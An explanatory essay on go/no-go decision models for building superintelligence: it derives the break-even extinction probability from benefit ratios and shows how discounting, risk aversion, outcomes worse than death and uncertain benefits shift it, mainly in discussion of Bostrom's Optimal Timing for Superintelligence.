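# Go/no-go models for a risky transformative technology: how catastrophe risk and benefit size decide the verdict

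## The choice the model describes

A go/no-go model evaluates a technology that may greatly improve human life or may kill everyone. It compares building the technology now with never building it, and gives the risk of disaster above which never building it is better. Most recent examples concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, but the method would work equally well for an engineered organism or a plan to cool the climate.

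### Two options, three outcomes

Building the technology kills everyone with probability p, the catastrophe probability, and in the simplest models it does so at once. With probability 1 − p it succeeds, and the people then alive get longer lives, better health and more to consume. If the technology is not built, life continues with its ordinary risks. The threshold probability, p*, is the value of p at which the two options are equally good. Building is better than abstaining only when p is below p*.

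Abstention is less safe than it can look, because people go on dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, and points out that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. He also counts dangers to humanity as a whole, which seem likely to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear.

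Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), respond to this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They write that delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence weren't going to kill the same people anyway. They add that the sick and dying probably have better chances without it, because gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can all advance in the meantime. Their response depends partly on a very high estimate of p, but it also makes a fair correction to the picture of abstention. Death rates would not stay at today's level without superintelligence, and every year that ordinary medicine adds to people's lives makes abstaining more attractive.

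### Expected value

These models compare the gamble of building with the certainty of abstaining by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without the technology, 100 if it succeeds, and immediate death if it fails. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, building is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 years, twice the value of abstaining. At 70% it is worth only 30 years, and abstaining is better. The break-even probability p* therefore lies between 20% and 70%. At any given catastrophe probability, the verdict depends only on the benefit ratio R, the value of success divided by the value of abstention, which is 2.5 here.

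Each person in this example gets either 100 more years or none, and 80 is only the average. If a million people each took such a gamble separately, their average gain would be close to 80 years. But an extinction risk affects everyone together and only once, so good and bad outcomes can't average out. Some people find plain expected value too bold for that reason. The models can build in more caution through the last of the four quantities below.

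### The quantities that set the values

The hazard rate, m, is the yearly probability of dying. If it never changes with age, remaining life expectancy is 1/m, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. A hazard of 2.5% a year gives 1/0.025 = 40 years, which is Bostrom's round figure for the average person alive today. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries face a hazard of about 0.07% a year, and someone whose hazard stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average.

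No real population has a constant hazard. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die annually. The actual number is less than a third of that, because deaths are concentrated in old age. Assuming a constant hazard gives the right average length of life but the wrong distribution of deaths over time. This error matters only when later years count for less than earlier ones.

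A quality weight, q, measures how good a year of life is, and multiplying years by their weight gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Health economists usually give full health a weight of 1, and one way to find the lower weights is to ask patients how much time they would trade to be well. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92. Go/no-go models also use q to represent improvement. Life today has a weight of 1, so if life after success were twice as good, 60 years of it would count as 120 QALYs.

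The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which a benefit loses weight with each year of delay. At 3%, a common middle value, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as the present year, and one a century from now counts about 5% as much. Over an endless future these weights add up to about 33, so even an endless life is worth no more than about 33 of today's years. The discount rate covers only impatience, because the hazard rate already includes the chance that a person will not live to enjoy a later benefit. Including that chance in both rates would count it twice.

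Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra benefit loses value as one has more of it. Bostrom illustrates it with a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining life and tails means immediate death. For someone with 40 years left, the expected value is 40 years either way, yet few people would flip. For years of life, Bostrom takes a middle value of γ = 0.26 from health-economics studies. With that value, 80 years are worth only 1.67 times as much as 40, and the flip would be worth taking only if heads gave at least about 102 years.

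In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies γ to consumption instead of years of life. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Both papers use the same formula, but a γ of 0.26 for years of life and a γ of 2 for consumption describe different preferences, so the second does not mean "eight times more cautious" than the first.

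### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Much of the public argument over superintelligence relies on comparisons, and each comparison assumes something about what happens to those who decline. The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that nobody can control an AI that can improve itself. They say that even a safer version is roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook, made the same comparison at a media roundtable in April 2024, as the International Telecommunication Union reported in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. He repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

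In ordinary Russian roulette, the revolver has six chambers and one round, so pulling the trigger carries a one-in-six risk of death. A player who puts the gun down is unharmed, and one who pulls the trigger and survives gains no health or years of life. In the model's terms, abstention is safe and success is worth no more than abstention, so R = 1. No risk is then worth taking, whether the gun holds one round or five.

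Comparisons with everyday safety standards work in much the same way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A traveller can stay on the ground or take an older plane. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell, who puts the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable closer to 1 in 100 million per year. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 80 deaths a year, compared with 62 million ordinary deaths. A healthy person in their early twenties already faces a yearly risk of death about 70,000 times as large. The standard makes sense if extinction is far worse than the same number of separate deaths, or if forgoing the technology leaves people safe. But it looks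 much too strict as a limit on the risk each living person should accept for their own sake when the potential benefit is large enough.

Hunt and Yampolskiy explicitly assume that there is "no hurry" to develop superintelligence. They appeal to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the whole human future is at stake, perhaps billions of years. On that scale, a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing, but a person of 80 would probably not live to see the end of it.

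Bostrom rejects the roulette comparison and instead compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months without treatment. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many years in better health. To use invented numbers, suppose the patient would live six months untreated and ten years after a successful operation. Even if the operation killed half of all patients, it would offer five years on average, compared with six months untreated. The patient would be unwise to refuse those odds, though they would be terrible for a healthy person, who can expect to live much longer without the operation.

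Bostrom is right about the baseline, since people die even if they forgo the technology. But the surgery comparison treats each living person as the patient. Humanity as a whole is not dying in that sense, because individuals die and their children carry on, whereas a failed operation here would leave no children. The comparison holds only if we count just the interests of people who already exist, a view Bostrom openly adopts for his paper. It also makes the decision look more urgent than it is for most people, since someone with 40 years left can wait much longer for a better surgeon than a heart patient with months to live.

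The patient also decides for himself. According to the ITU, Russell complained in 2024 that private entities play with the lives of the entire human race "for private gain", and in 2026 he called it a dereliction of duty for governments to allow this. His objection is partly about who makes the decision, and it would still apply if p were small. A go/no-go model has no term for consent, so it can show that a gamble is good on average, by a chosen measure, for the people exposed to it, but not whether anyone had the right to take it for them.

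### Why a model with only two options is useful

Philosophers and economists have been working on this trade-off for over two decades. Bostrom's list of earlier work starts with his 2003 paper on the cost of delaying technology and includes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth and existential risk, a short model of deployment risk by Binder (2021), and Jones. Few of these are strictly go/no-go models. Jones, for instance, calculates how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but adds to the risk of extinction for as long as it runs, and the answer can be not to run it at all. The first and simplest model in Bostrom's paper is a choice between now and never.

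Real decisions are more complicated than the model's. Developers release AI systems step by step, so there may be no single moment of launch, as Bostrom acknowledges. The choice also doesn't belong to any one person. According to Bove, Russell told reporters in New Delhi that he believes the heads of the main AI companies each want to disarm, but that they cannot do so alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Few people argue outright that superintelligence should never be built. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

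The case for the two-option model is that a reader can work it through on paper, changing one input at a time to see whether the verdict changes. This helps separate disagreements that are often mixed together in ordinary debate. Two people who disagree about superintelligence may differ over p, how good success would be, what abstention is worth, or whose lives to count. Jones aims to show the forces that shape the answer rather than calculate it exactly, since it depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. Bostrom, introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and warns that the paper leaves out important factors. Richer models that allow for delay use the same hazard rates, quality weights and discounting, so a mistake about what abstention is worth would carry over to them.

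## Deriving the threshold probability

In the earlier example, a person could expect 40 more years of life without the technology, 100 if it succeeded and none if it failed. The break-even probability of failure lay between 20% and 70%, and is exactly 60%. Deriving it takes a few lines of algebra, which also cover cases where people survive failure, where failure is worse than death, or where success brings little benefit.

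### The general rule

Call the value of success S, the value of catastrophe F and the value of abstention N. Building leads to success with probability 1 − p and to catastrophe with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p)S + pF = S − p(S − F)

The right-hand form is easier to read. Building is worth as much as success, minus the drop from success to catastrophe multiplied by the chance of that drop. It is better than abstaining when

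S − p(S − F) > N

Success is better than catastrophe, so S − F is positive and we can divide by it:

p < (S − N)/(S − F)

The fraction on the right is the threshold p*. Its numerator is how much better success is than abstention, and its denominator is how much better success is than catastrophe. In the example, p* is (100 − 40)/(100 − 0) = 60%. If success is no better than abstention, as in Russian roulette, the numerator is zero and no risk is worth taking. If abstention is as bad as catastrophe, the numerator equals the denominator and p* is 100%, because going ahead can't leave people worse off than abstaining.

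The rule uses only differences between values, so the threshold is the same wherever the count of years starts. For a 33-year-old who would live to 73 without the technology and to 1,433 with it, counting from birth gives S = 1,433, N = 73 and F = 33, and a threshold of 1,360/1,400 = 97.1%. Counting from today gives S = 1,400, N = 40 and F = 0, and the same threshold.

### The benefit ratio and the odds

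Most go/no-go models count from today and give immediate death a value of zero. With F = 0 the threshold is (S − N)/S, and since R is S divided by N,

p* = 1 − 1/R

This shortcut works only when F is zero. Applying it to the 33-year-old's ages from birth would give R = 1,433/73 = 19.6 and a threshold of 94.9%, which is too low because the 33 years already lived are not at stake.

Bostrom gives the same rule in terms of hazard rates (m) and quality weights (q), with subscript 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. He finds that launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). Remaining life expectancy is 1/m, so abstention is worth q₀/m₀ and success is worth q₁/m₁. The fraction in his formula is therefore 1/R.

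The rule is often easier to use as odds. Since p* = (R − 1)/R and 1 − p* = 1/R, dividing one by the other gives

p*/(1 − p*) = R − 1

When F is zero, the highest odds of catastrophe worth accepting equal the proportional gain from success. If success adds 50% to the value of people's lives, the limit is 1 to 2, or one catastrophe for every two successes, which is a probability of one-third. When F is not zero, the limit is (S − N)/(N − F), the possible gain divided by the possible loss.

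The figures in this table are arithmetic from the two formulas, with 40 years as the value of abstention.

| R | Years of life after success | Break-even odds | p* | Slope, 1/R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 42 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 0.91 |
| 1.1 | 44 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 400 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 35 | 1,400 | 34 to 1 | 97.1% | 0.0008 |

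The last row is Bostrom's main case, in which success stops people from ageing.

We can also solve the formula for the benefit needed to justify a given risk. Building is worthwhile only if R is above 1/(1 − p). Bostrom describes critics who ask whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. At p = 10%, R needs to exceed only about 1.11, so for people with 40 years left, success would need to add only about four and a half years. Many readers will find that too small a reward for such a risk. Their reaction is a reason to doubt that average years of life capture everything at stake, but it does not show a mistake in the algebra.

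The row for R = 2 is Bostrom's coin flip for a doubled lifespan. He suspects that people might refuse even if heads also brought a modest bonus, such as $10,000 or one extra year. For someone with 40 years left, the extra year raises R to 81/40 = 2.025 and p* to 50.6%, so by the formula they should now accept a 50% risk. They may still refuse without having miscalculated, because R is the ratio of the two outcomes' values, which equals the ratio of their lengths only if every year counts the same. If the largest risk they would take for a doubled lifespan is 30%, the doubled lifespan is worth 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much to them as the ordinary one.

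### How sensitive the verdict is to the size of the benefit

The last column gives the derivative of p* = 1 − 1/R, the rate at which the threshold changes with R. At R = 1.1, raising R by 0.01 raises the threshold by about 0.8 percentage points. At R = 35, the same increase raises it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

In Bostrom's tables, if people live 1,400 years after success, the threshold is 97.1% when those years are no better than today's, 98.6% when they are twice as good and 99.7% when they are ten times as good. If they live only 60 years, the three thresholds are 33.3%, 66.7% and 93.3%. Doubling the quality of life therefore raises the threshold by 33 points with 60 years of life, but by only about one and a half points with 1,400.

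So anyone who expects a modest benefit needs to estimate it carefully, because an error of a few per cent can reverse the verdict. When the expected benefit is huge, precision rarely matters. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that its figure of 1,400 years could just as well have been a million or a billion. A million years would raise R to 25,000 and the threshold to 99.996%, but someone who puts the risk at 20% or 80% would get the same verdict with 1,400 years as with a million.

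Once the benefit is large, making it larger matters mainly to people who think catastrophe nearly certain. The smallest chance of success that makes building worthwhile is 1/R, so doubling R always halves it. For someone who puts p at 99%, a benefit ratio of 35 is too small and a ratio of 101 is just enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who on Bostrom's reading regard doom as almost certain, therefore have a reason to care whether success would mean 1,400 years of life or 14,000.

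### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's simple model treats failure as immediate death for everyone. A failed launch could instead leave people alive in conditions so bad that they would rather have died at once, and F is then negative. With R = 35 and F = −35N, failure is as bad as success is good, and the threshold is

(35 − 1)/(35 + 35) = 48.6%

That is half the threshold for simple death. If failure is as bad as success is good, p* = (1 − 1/R)/2, which stays below 50% however large the benefit. The simple model allows very high risks because success can be enormously good while failure loses at most one ordinary lifetime.

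Not every failure has to be this bad for the threshold to fall. If one failure in ten has a value of −35N and the other nine simply kill everyone, the average is F = −3.5N and p* is 88.3%. If that one failure in ten is instead a thousand times as bad as an ordinary life is good, F is −100N and p* drops to 25.2%. (These are invented inputs, and the results are arithmetic.)

Another commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that such outcomes would be typical of near-misses, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI the right aims. The commenter thinks one kind of near-miss is becoming more likely by the day, in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Someone replied that servitude would lose its economic purpose once machines do everything better than people. The commenter answered that the motive would be social dominance, which has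 many ugly examples in history. A different participant pointed out that medicine able to cure all disease and ageing could also be used to inflict fates far worse than any possible now.

This last point matters most for the formula, because the assumption that makes R large, that technology could keep a person alive for many centuries, also makes a very negative F possible. We can't make that assumption for R and ignore its effect on F. Whether anyone would be likely to use the technology that way is a separate question, and the thread contains intuitions about human nature but no evidence that would settle it. Anyone who gives such outcomes a probability of zero should say so, because even a small probability of a very bad outcome can outweigh everything else in F.

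### Failures that people survive

Failure can also be milder than the simple model assumes. Suppose a failed launch kills half of humanity and leaves the rest with the lives they would have had anyway, so F = 0.5N. At R = 1.5 the threshold rises from 33.3% to 0.5/1 = 50%, and at R = 35 it rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

If a failure kills only half of the people instead of everyone, the acceptable chance of failure rises but does not double, because survivors of a failed launch still miss the benefit. Doubling it from one-third to 66.7% would keep each person's chance of death at one-third, but building would then be worth 0.333 × 1.5 + 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.83 of an ordinary life, which is worse than abstaining.

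If F is at least as large as N, p* is 100% and even certain failure is no reason to abstain. Bostrom notes that, under his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with ours) is plausibly as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die. This doesn't conflict with his 97% figure, which refers to the probability of extinction.

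But survival alone is not enough to reach 100%. People must on average do at least as well after the failure as they would have done without the technology. An outcome meets this condition if everyone survives with an ordinary life, but also if 34 out of every 35 people die and the last one lives for 1,400 years, since both average 40 years per person. The formula assigns the two outcomes the same value.

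### Benefits that may not arrive

A technology can spare everyone and still disappoint. Let s be the probability that the promised benefit arrives, given that the launch does not end in catastrophe, and suppose that life otherwise goes on as it would have done. In units of N, surviving the launch is then worth sR + (1 − s), or 1 + s(R − 1). The threshold becomes

p* = 1 − 1/(1 + s(R − 1))

In odds form this is s(R − 1), so halving the chance of the benefit halves the break-even odds. At R = 35, a benefit that is certain to follow survival gives odds of 34 to 1. If s is 10%, the odds are 3.4 to 1 and p* is 77%. If s is 1%, they are 0.34 to 1 and p* is 25%. By this measure, even a 1% chance of 1,400-year lives would justify a 20% risk of extinction. But someone who puts the risk at 30% can reject the gamble by doubting that the benefits will come, without disputing how good they would be.

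The same formula applies if the benefit is certain but reaches only a share s of the population. A commenter on the forum version suggests this could happen if, for example, elites keep life-extending treatments for themselves, whole countries are excluded or distribution is slow. In the commenter's extreme case, only 3,000 billionaires live 1,400 years. The commenter calculates a world average of 40.00005 years, but with eight billion people it is about 40.0005. Even with that correction, R is so close to 1 that the threshold is only about one in 78,000.

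Bostrom's simple model assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If the treatments would reach only 10% of people, the threshold for the average person falls from 97.1% to 77%. But if people know in advance who would be treated, their interests conflict. The threshold is still 97.1% for the tenth who would be treated, and it is zero for everyone else, because they would take on a risk and receive nothing for it.

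### Background risks that the technology would remove

Abstaining might also end in catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, map the ways a superintelligence could go badly wrong, but they also note that a good outcome could help address other global catastrophic risks.

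Let b be the probability that a catastrophe of this kind kills everyone if they abstain, and assume that success would remove the danger completely. Abstention is then worth only (1 − b)N. If R still compares success with an abstention free of such dangers, the threshold is

p* = 1 − (1 − b)/R

A background risk of 10% raises p* from 33.3% to 40% at R = 1.5, but only from 97.1% to 97.4% at R = 35. It makes the greatest difference when removing that risk is the technology's only benefit. In that case R = 1 and the formula gives p* = b, so people should build if the risk from building is smaller than the background risk. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that building superintelligence to reduce existential risk pays off only if the one-off risk of building it is lower than the risk that would otherwise accumulate over several decades. That condition is correct if reducing risk is the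 only aim, but too strict if success would also give people longer or better lives.

The formula also treats the background catastrophe as immediate. If a disaster struck halfway through someone's remaining 40 years, they would lose 20 years, so a 10% chance of such a disaster should count as b = 5%.

The general rule can handle several of these changes at once. Suppose that R is again 35, the benefit has a 10% chance of arriving, one failure in ten is as bad as the full benefit would be good, and abstaining carries a 5% background risk that any non-catastrophic launch would remove. In units of an ordinary life, S = 4.4, F = −3.5 and N = 0.95. The threshold is (4.4 − 0.95)/(4.4 + 3.5) = 43.7%, less than half the original 97.1%, although the best outcome is still a life of 1,400 years.

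### Common mistakes

When the size of the benefit is uncertain, the expected-value threshold is calculated from the average benefit. Suppose success is equally likely to mean R = 35 or R = 1.05. The average is R = 18.025, which gives a threshold of 94.5%. People sometimes calculate a threshold for each possibility and average those instead. Here the two thresholds are 97.1% and 4.8%, and their average is 51%. Averaging thresholds gives too little weight to the large benefit, because p* barely rises once R is already big.

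Averaging ratios can also mislead. Suppose success is worth 80 years, while abstention is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60. The ratios are 4 and 1.33, and their average gives a threshold of 62.5%. The correct figure is 50%, because abstention is worth 40 years on average. The safest method is to average S, F and N separately, then apply the general rule once.

Averaging the benefits correctly can, uncomfortably, let the most extravagant possibility determine the result. A 1% chance of a benefit ratio of one million produces a threshold of about 99.99%, even if the other 99% of successes bring nothing. Bostrom deliberately leaves out the more exotic possibilities, remarking that remaining lifespan might otherwise have an infinite expected value both with and without superintelligence. The formula would then give no answer, because R would be infinity divided by infinity.

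A background risk raises p* only to the extent that the technology would reduce it. If a 10% risk of nuclear war would remain after a successful launch, it reduces S and N by the same proportion and cancels out. At R = 1.5, the threshold is then 33.3%, and putting it at 40% wrongly assumes that success would eliminate the risk. If success cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the threshold would be 1 − 0.9/(0.95 × 1.5) = 36.8%. If success made war more likely, the threshold would fall below 33.3%.

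At p*, building is worth exactly as much as abstaining, so at a risk just below p* it is only barely better. Reading p* as an acceptable level of risk is the mistake with the most serious consequences. With R = 35 and a risk of 97%, building gives an average of 42 years, two more than abstaining, and almost certainly kills everyone. At a risk of 50%, the average is 700 years. Building beats abstaining in both cases, but only the second leaves much room for error.

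Bostrom encourages this misreading by calling the thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk" in his table titles. One commenter read the 97% figure this way and combined it with a footnote where Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity killed. The commenter argued that the model would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying, yet it seems better than a 97% chance of extinction to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors could have children.

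Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. It is not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", he said, and saying so would at least risk being highly misleading. He thought the life-expectancy result worth stating because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. He added that the model ignores how benefits and harms are distributed, and the possibility that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. He also suggested that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technological progress continue, even if the measured consequences were the same. This reasonably answers the commenter's comparison, but it relies on a moral distinction that S, F and N do not contain. Anyone who accepts that distinction can't then treat a risk below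 p* as enough reason to build.

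## Measuring the benefit in years of life

Bostrom measures the values of success and abstention in years of life. This unit is easy to understand, and it makes the benefit of superintelligence look enormous, because a cure for ageing would lengthen lives many times over. But a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the threshold in his main case from 97.1% to 44.2%, with the same death rates.

### Forty years or 1,400

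The 40-year figure is world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded down. This method is rough because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, so on average they live past 73. But the error hardly matters in the main case, where using 45 years instead of 40 would give a threshold of 96.8%.

Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, and keep it there. His figure of 1,400 years comes from a rate of 0.07% a year, within a range of 0.05% to 0.08%. The ends of that range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, with thresholds of 98% and 96.8%. People would still die, mostly from external causes such as accidents, and about half would be dead within 970 years.

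To turn a death rate into a value, we add up all the future years a person might live, multiplying each by its quality and by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. With a constant hazard m, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt), where e is about 2.718. Adding up q·e^(−mt) over all future time gives q/m. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q₀/m₀ and life after a successful launch q₁/m₁, which gives the threshold already derived:

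p* = 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Bostrom works this out for two lengths of life after success and three levels of quality. His two tables fit into one:

| Quality of life after success | p* with 1,400 years | p* with 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

If life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400 years, the added length alone is enough to favor launching for almost everyone. For someone who expects no improvement in daily life and puts the risk of extinction at 90%, launching still raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

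The 60-year column assumes that the technology succeeds but people still age. In that case, someone who put the risk of catastrophe at one in two would want to launch only if life also became at least a third better. They would therefore have to judge what daily life would be like, which is much harder than judging death rates.

### Giving later years less weight

These thresholds count a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tests discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. In the sum above, a discount rate works just like an extra hazard, because both reduce the weight of a year by a fixed proportion for every year of waiting. We can therefore replace m with m + ρ:

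p* = 1 − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

At a discount rate of 3%, an ordinary remaining life is worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 of today's years, and a 1,400-year life is worth 1/0.0307 = 32.6. Discounting removes a little over half the value of the ordinary life but almost 98% of the value of the long one, because most of the long life lies centuries away, so the benefit ratio falls from 35 to 1.79. With quality unchanged, the threshold is 60.7% at a discount rate of 1.5%, 44.2% at 3% and 32.4% at 5%.

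Bostrom does not print these thresholds, but his tables on launch timing provide a check. Each table has a row for the case where safety research makes no progress. In that case waiting gains nothing, so the best choice is to launch at once or never. He gives the best choice for risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. If the formula is right, p* should lie between the highest risk at which he finds that launching at once is best and the lowest at which he finds that never launching is best.

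| Discount rate and quality after success | p* from the formula | Highest risk with "launch" | Lowest risk with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same quality | 97.1% | 95% | 99% |
| 1.5%, same quality | 60.7% | 50% | 80% |
| 3%, same quality | 44.2% | 20% | 50% |
| 5%, same quality | 32.4% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.5%, twice as good | 80.4% | 80% | 95% |
| 3%, twice as good | 72.1% | 50% | 80% |
| 5%, twice as good | 66.2% | 50% | 80% |
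| 3%, ten times as good | 94.4% | 80% | 95% |

All eight agree. Most of the gaps are too wide to reveal a small error, but 80.4% is just above a risk marked "launch" and 94.4% is just below one marked "never".

A better quality of life offsets much of the effect of discounting because people would enjoy it from the first day. If life after success were twice as good, the threshold would stay above 50% however impatient people were, since even the present year would be worth double.

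The model's constant hazard spreads deaths unrealistically over time, which also matters once later years count for less. Suppose instead that ages are spread evenly from birth to 80 and everyone dies at 80. People still have 40 years left on average, but more of those years fall within the next few decades. At a 3% discount rate, they are worth 20.7 of today's years instead of 18.2, and the threshold drops from 44.2% to 36.4%. Real populations are closer to this one than to the model's, so the discounted thresholds are probably several points too high.

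### Risk aversion over length of life

A person might also value a tenth extra century less than the first, quite apart from how far away it is. Bostrom represents this with a power function, in which x years of life have a value of x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). For any γ below 1, immediate death has a value of zero, and the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (1/R)^(1−γ)

With his medium value of γ = 0.26, a life 35 times as long is worth 35^0.74 = 13.9 times as much, so the threshold falls only from 97.1% to 92.8%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, R is 3.58 and the threshold falls from 72.1% to 61.1%. His low and high values of γ, 0.15 and 0.35, would put that threshold at 66.2% and 56.4% respectively. The "no progress" row for this case again changes from "launch" to "never" between 50% and 80%.

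Risk aversion of this strength therefore matters much less than discounting. Under the power function, each additional year adds less value but the total keeps rising, whereas a 3% discount rate caps the value of even an endless life.

The formula breaks down when γ reaches 1. With R = 35, the threshold is 29.9% at γ = 0.9, 3.5% at γ = 0.99, and zero at γ = 1. At γ = 1, the value of x years is the logarithm of x, which falls without limit as x approaches zero. The value also falls without limit at any higher γ. Immediate death is then infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can make up for even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. People accept larger risks than that when they drive to work, so a γ of 1 or more would poorly describe anyone's caution about death. Jones can use a γ of 2 without this problem because he applies it to consumption.

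Bostrom takes his values of γ from health economics. He cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who fitted curves to the value people place on different lengths of life in various states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power function predicted best overall. Estimates of the exponent typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85. Since γ is 1 minus the exponent, this puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35.

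Such studies can give some evidence about the choice between 40 years and 60, where a γ of 0.26 lowers the threshold from 33.3% to 25.9%. They are much weaker evidence about 1,400 years, because no survey respondent has lived for centuries and the threshold depends on the shape of the curve far beyond ordinary lifespans. As a check, Bostrom also tries an exponential function, which levels off towards a maximum value. He gets broadly similar results, but he chose the exponential curve to match the power curve's relative risk aversion at about 65 discounted years, which is the size of the benefit itself.

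If the curves are instead matched at 20 years, a length of life that people can judge, they nearly agree about ordinary lifespans. Going from 20 years to 40 multiplies the value of a life by 1.67 on the power curve and by 1.77 on the exponential one. But for a 1,400-year life without discounting, the power curve gives a threshold of 92.8% and the exponential curve gives 59.5%, and lengthening life further, by any amount, would not noticeably raise the second figure. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart from surveys about ordinary lifespans, yet the choice between them moves the threshold by 33 points.

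The calculation may also count impatience twice. Someone may value their fortieth remaining year less than their fifth just because it comes later, and an exponent estimated from undiscounted lifespans would include that impatience. Bostrom applies the exponent to lifespans he has already discounted. If the two adjustments overlap, the 61.1% figure is too low.

### Is 1,400 years a cautious assumption?

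Bostrom calls the figure conservative. A superintelligence could also prevent deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression, and he leaves out mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer and might allow backups. In the discussion under the forum version, he said he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", as an illustration.

Both descriptions are reasonable for a world without ageing. But almost all of the benefit comes from assuming that ageing would end, and the simple model treats this as certain whenever the launch does not kill everyone. The next table applies the formulas to shorter and longer lives after success.

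| Life expectancy after success | p*, no discounting | p*, 3% discount rate | p*, 3% and twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 15.2% | 57.6% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27.3% | 63.6% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 44.2% | 72.1% |
| Endless | 100% | 45.5% | 72.7% |

Without discounting, a lifespan of 200 years is enough for a threshold of 80%, so the model's startling result doesn't require anyone to live for a millennium, though it does require medicine to do far more than it ever has. With a 3% discount rate, extending life from 1,400 years to forever raises the threshold by just over one percentage point, and whether daily life gets better matters more than whether people live to 200 or to 1,400.

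How soon the treatments arrive can matter even more. In the model, everyone's death rate falls on the day of the launch. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that AI systems short of superintelligence would probably not reduce mortality quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might design a treatment much faster, but someone would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it to eight billion patients.

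Suppose that death rates stay at today's level for ten years after a successful launch and then fall to 0.07%. Without discounting, this delay lowers the threshold only from 97.1% to 96.4%. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, it lowers the threshold from 44.2% to 31.3%, and a twenty-year delay would lower it to 20.8%. The threshold falls because many people would die before the treatment reached them and the survivors' extra years would come later.

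As of late 2026, the case for AI-driven rejuvenation rests on reasoning about what much greater intelligence could discover. Bostrom describes regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restoring clogged arteries to a youthful condition. He cites a 1999 book on nanomedicine, his own 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. These works describe what might become possible, and none reports a treatment that reverses human ageing. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper as reckless but accepts that the prospects for radical life extension after a successful launch "do look excellent".

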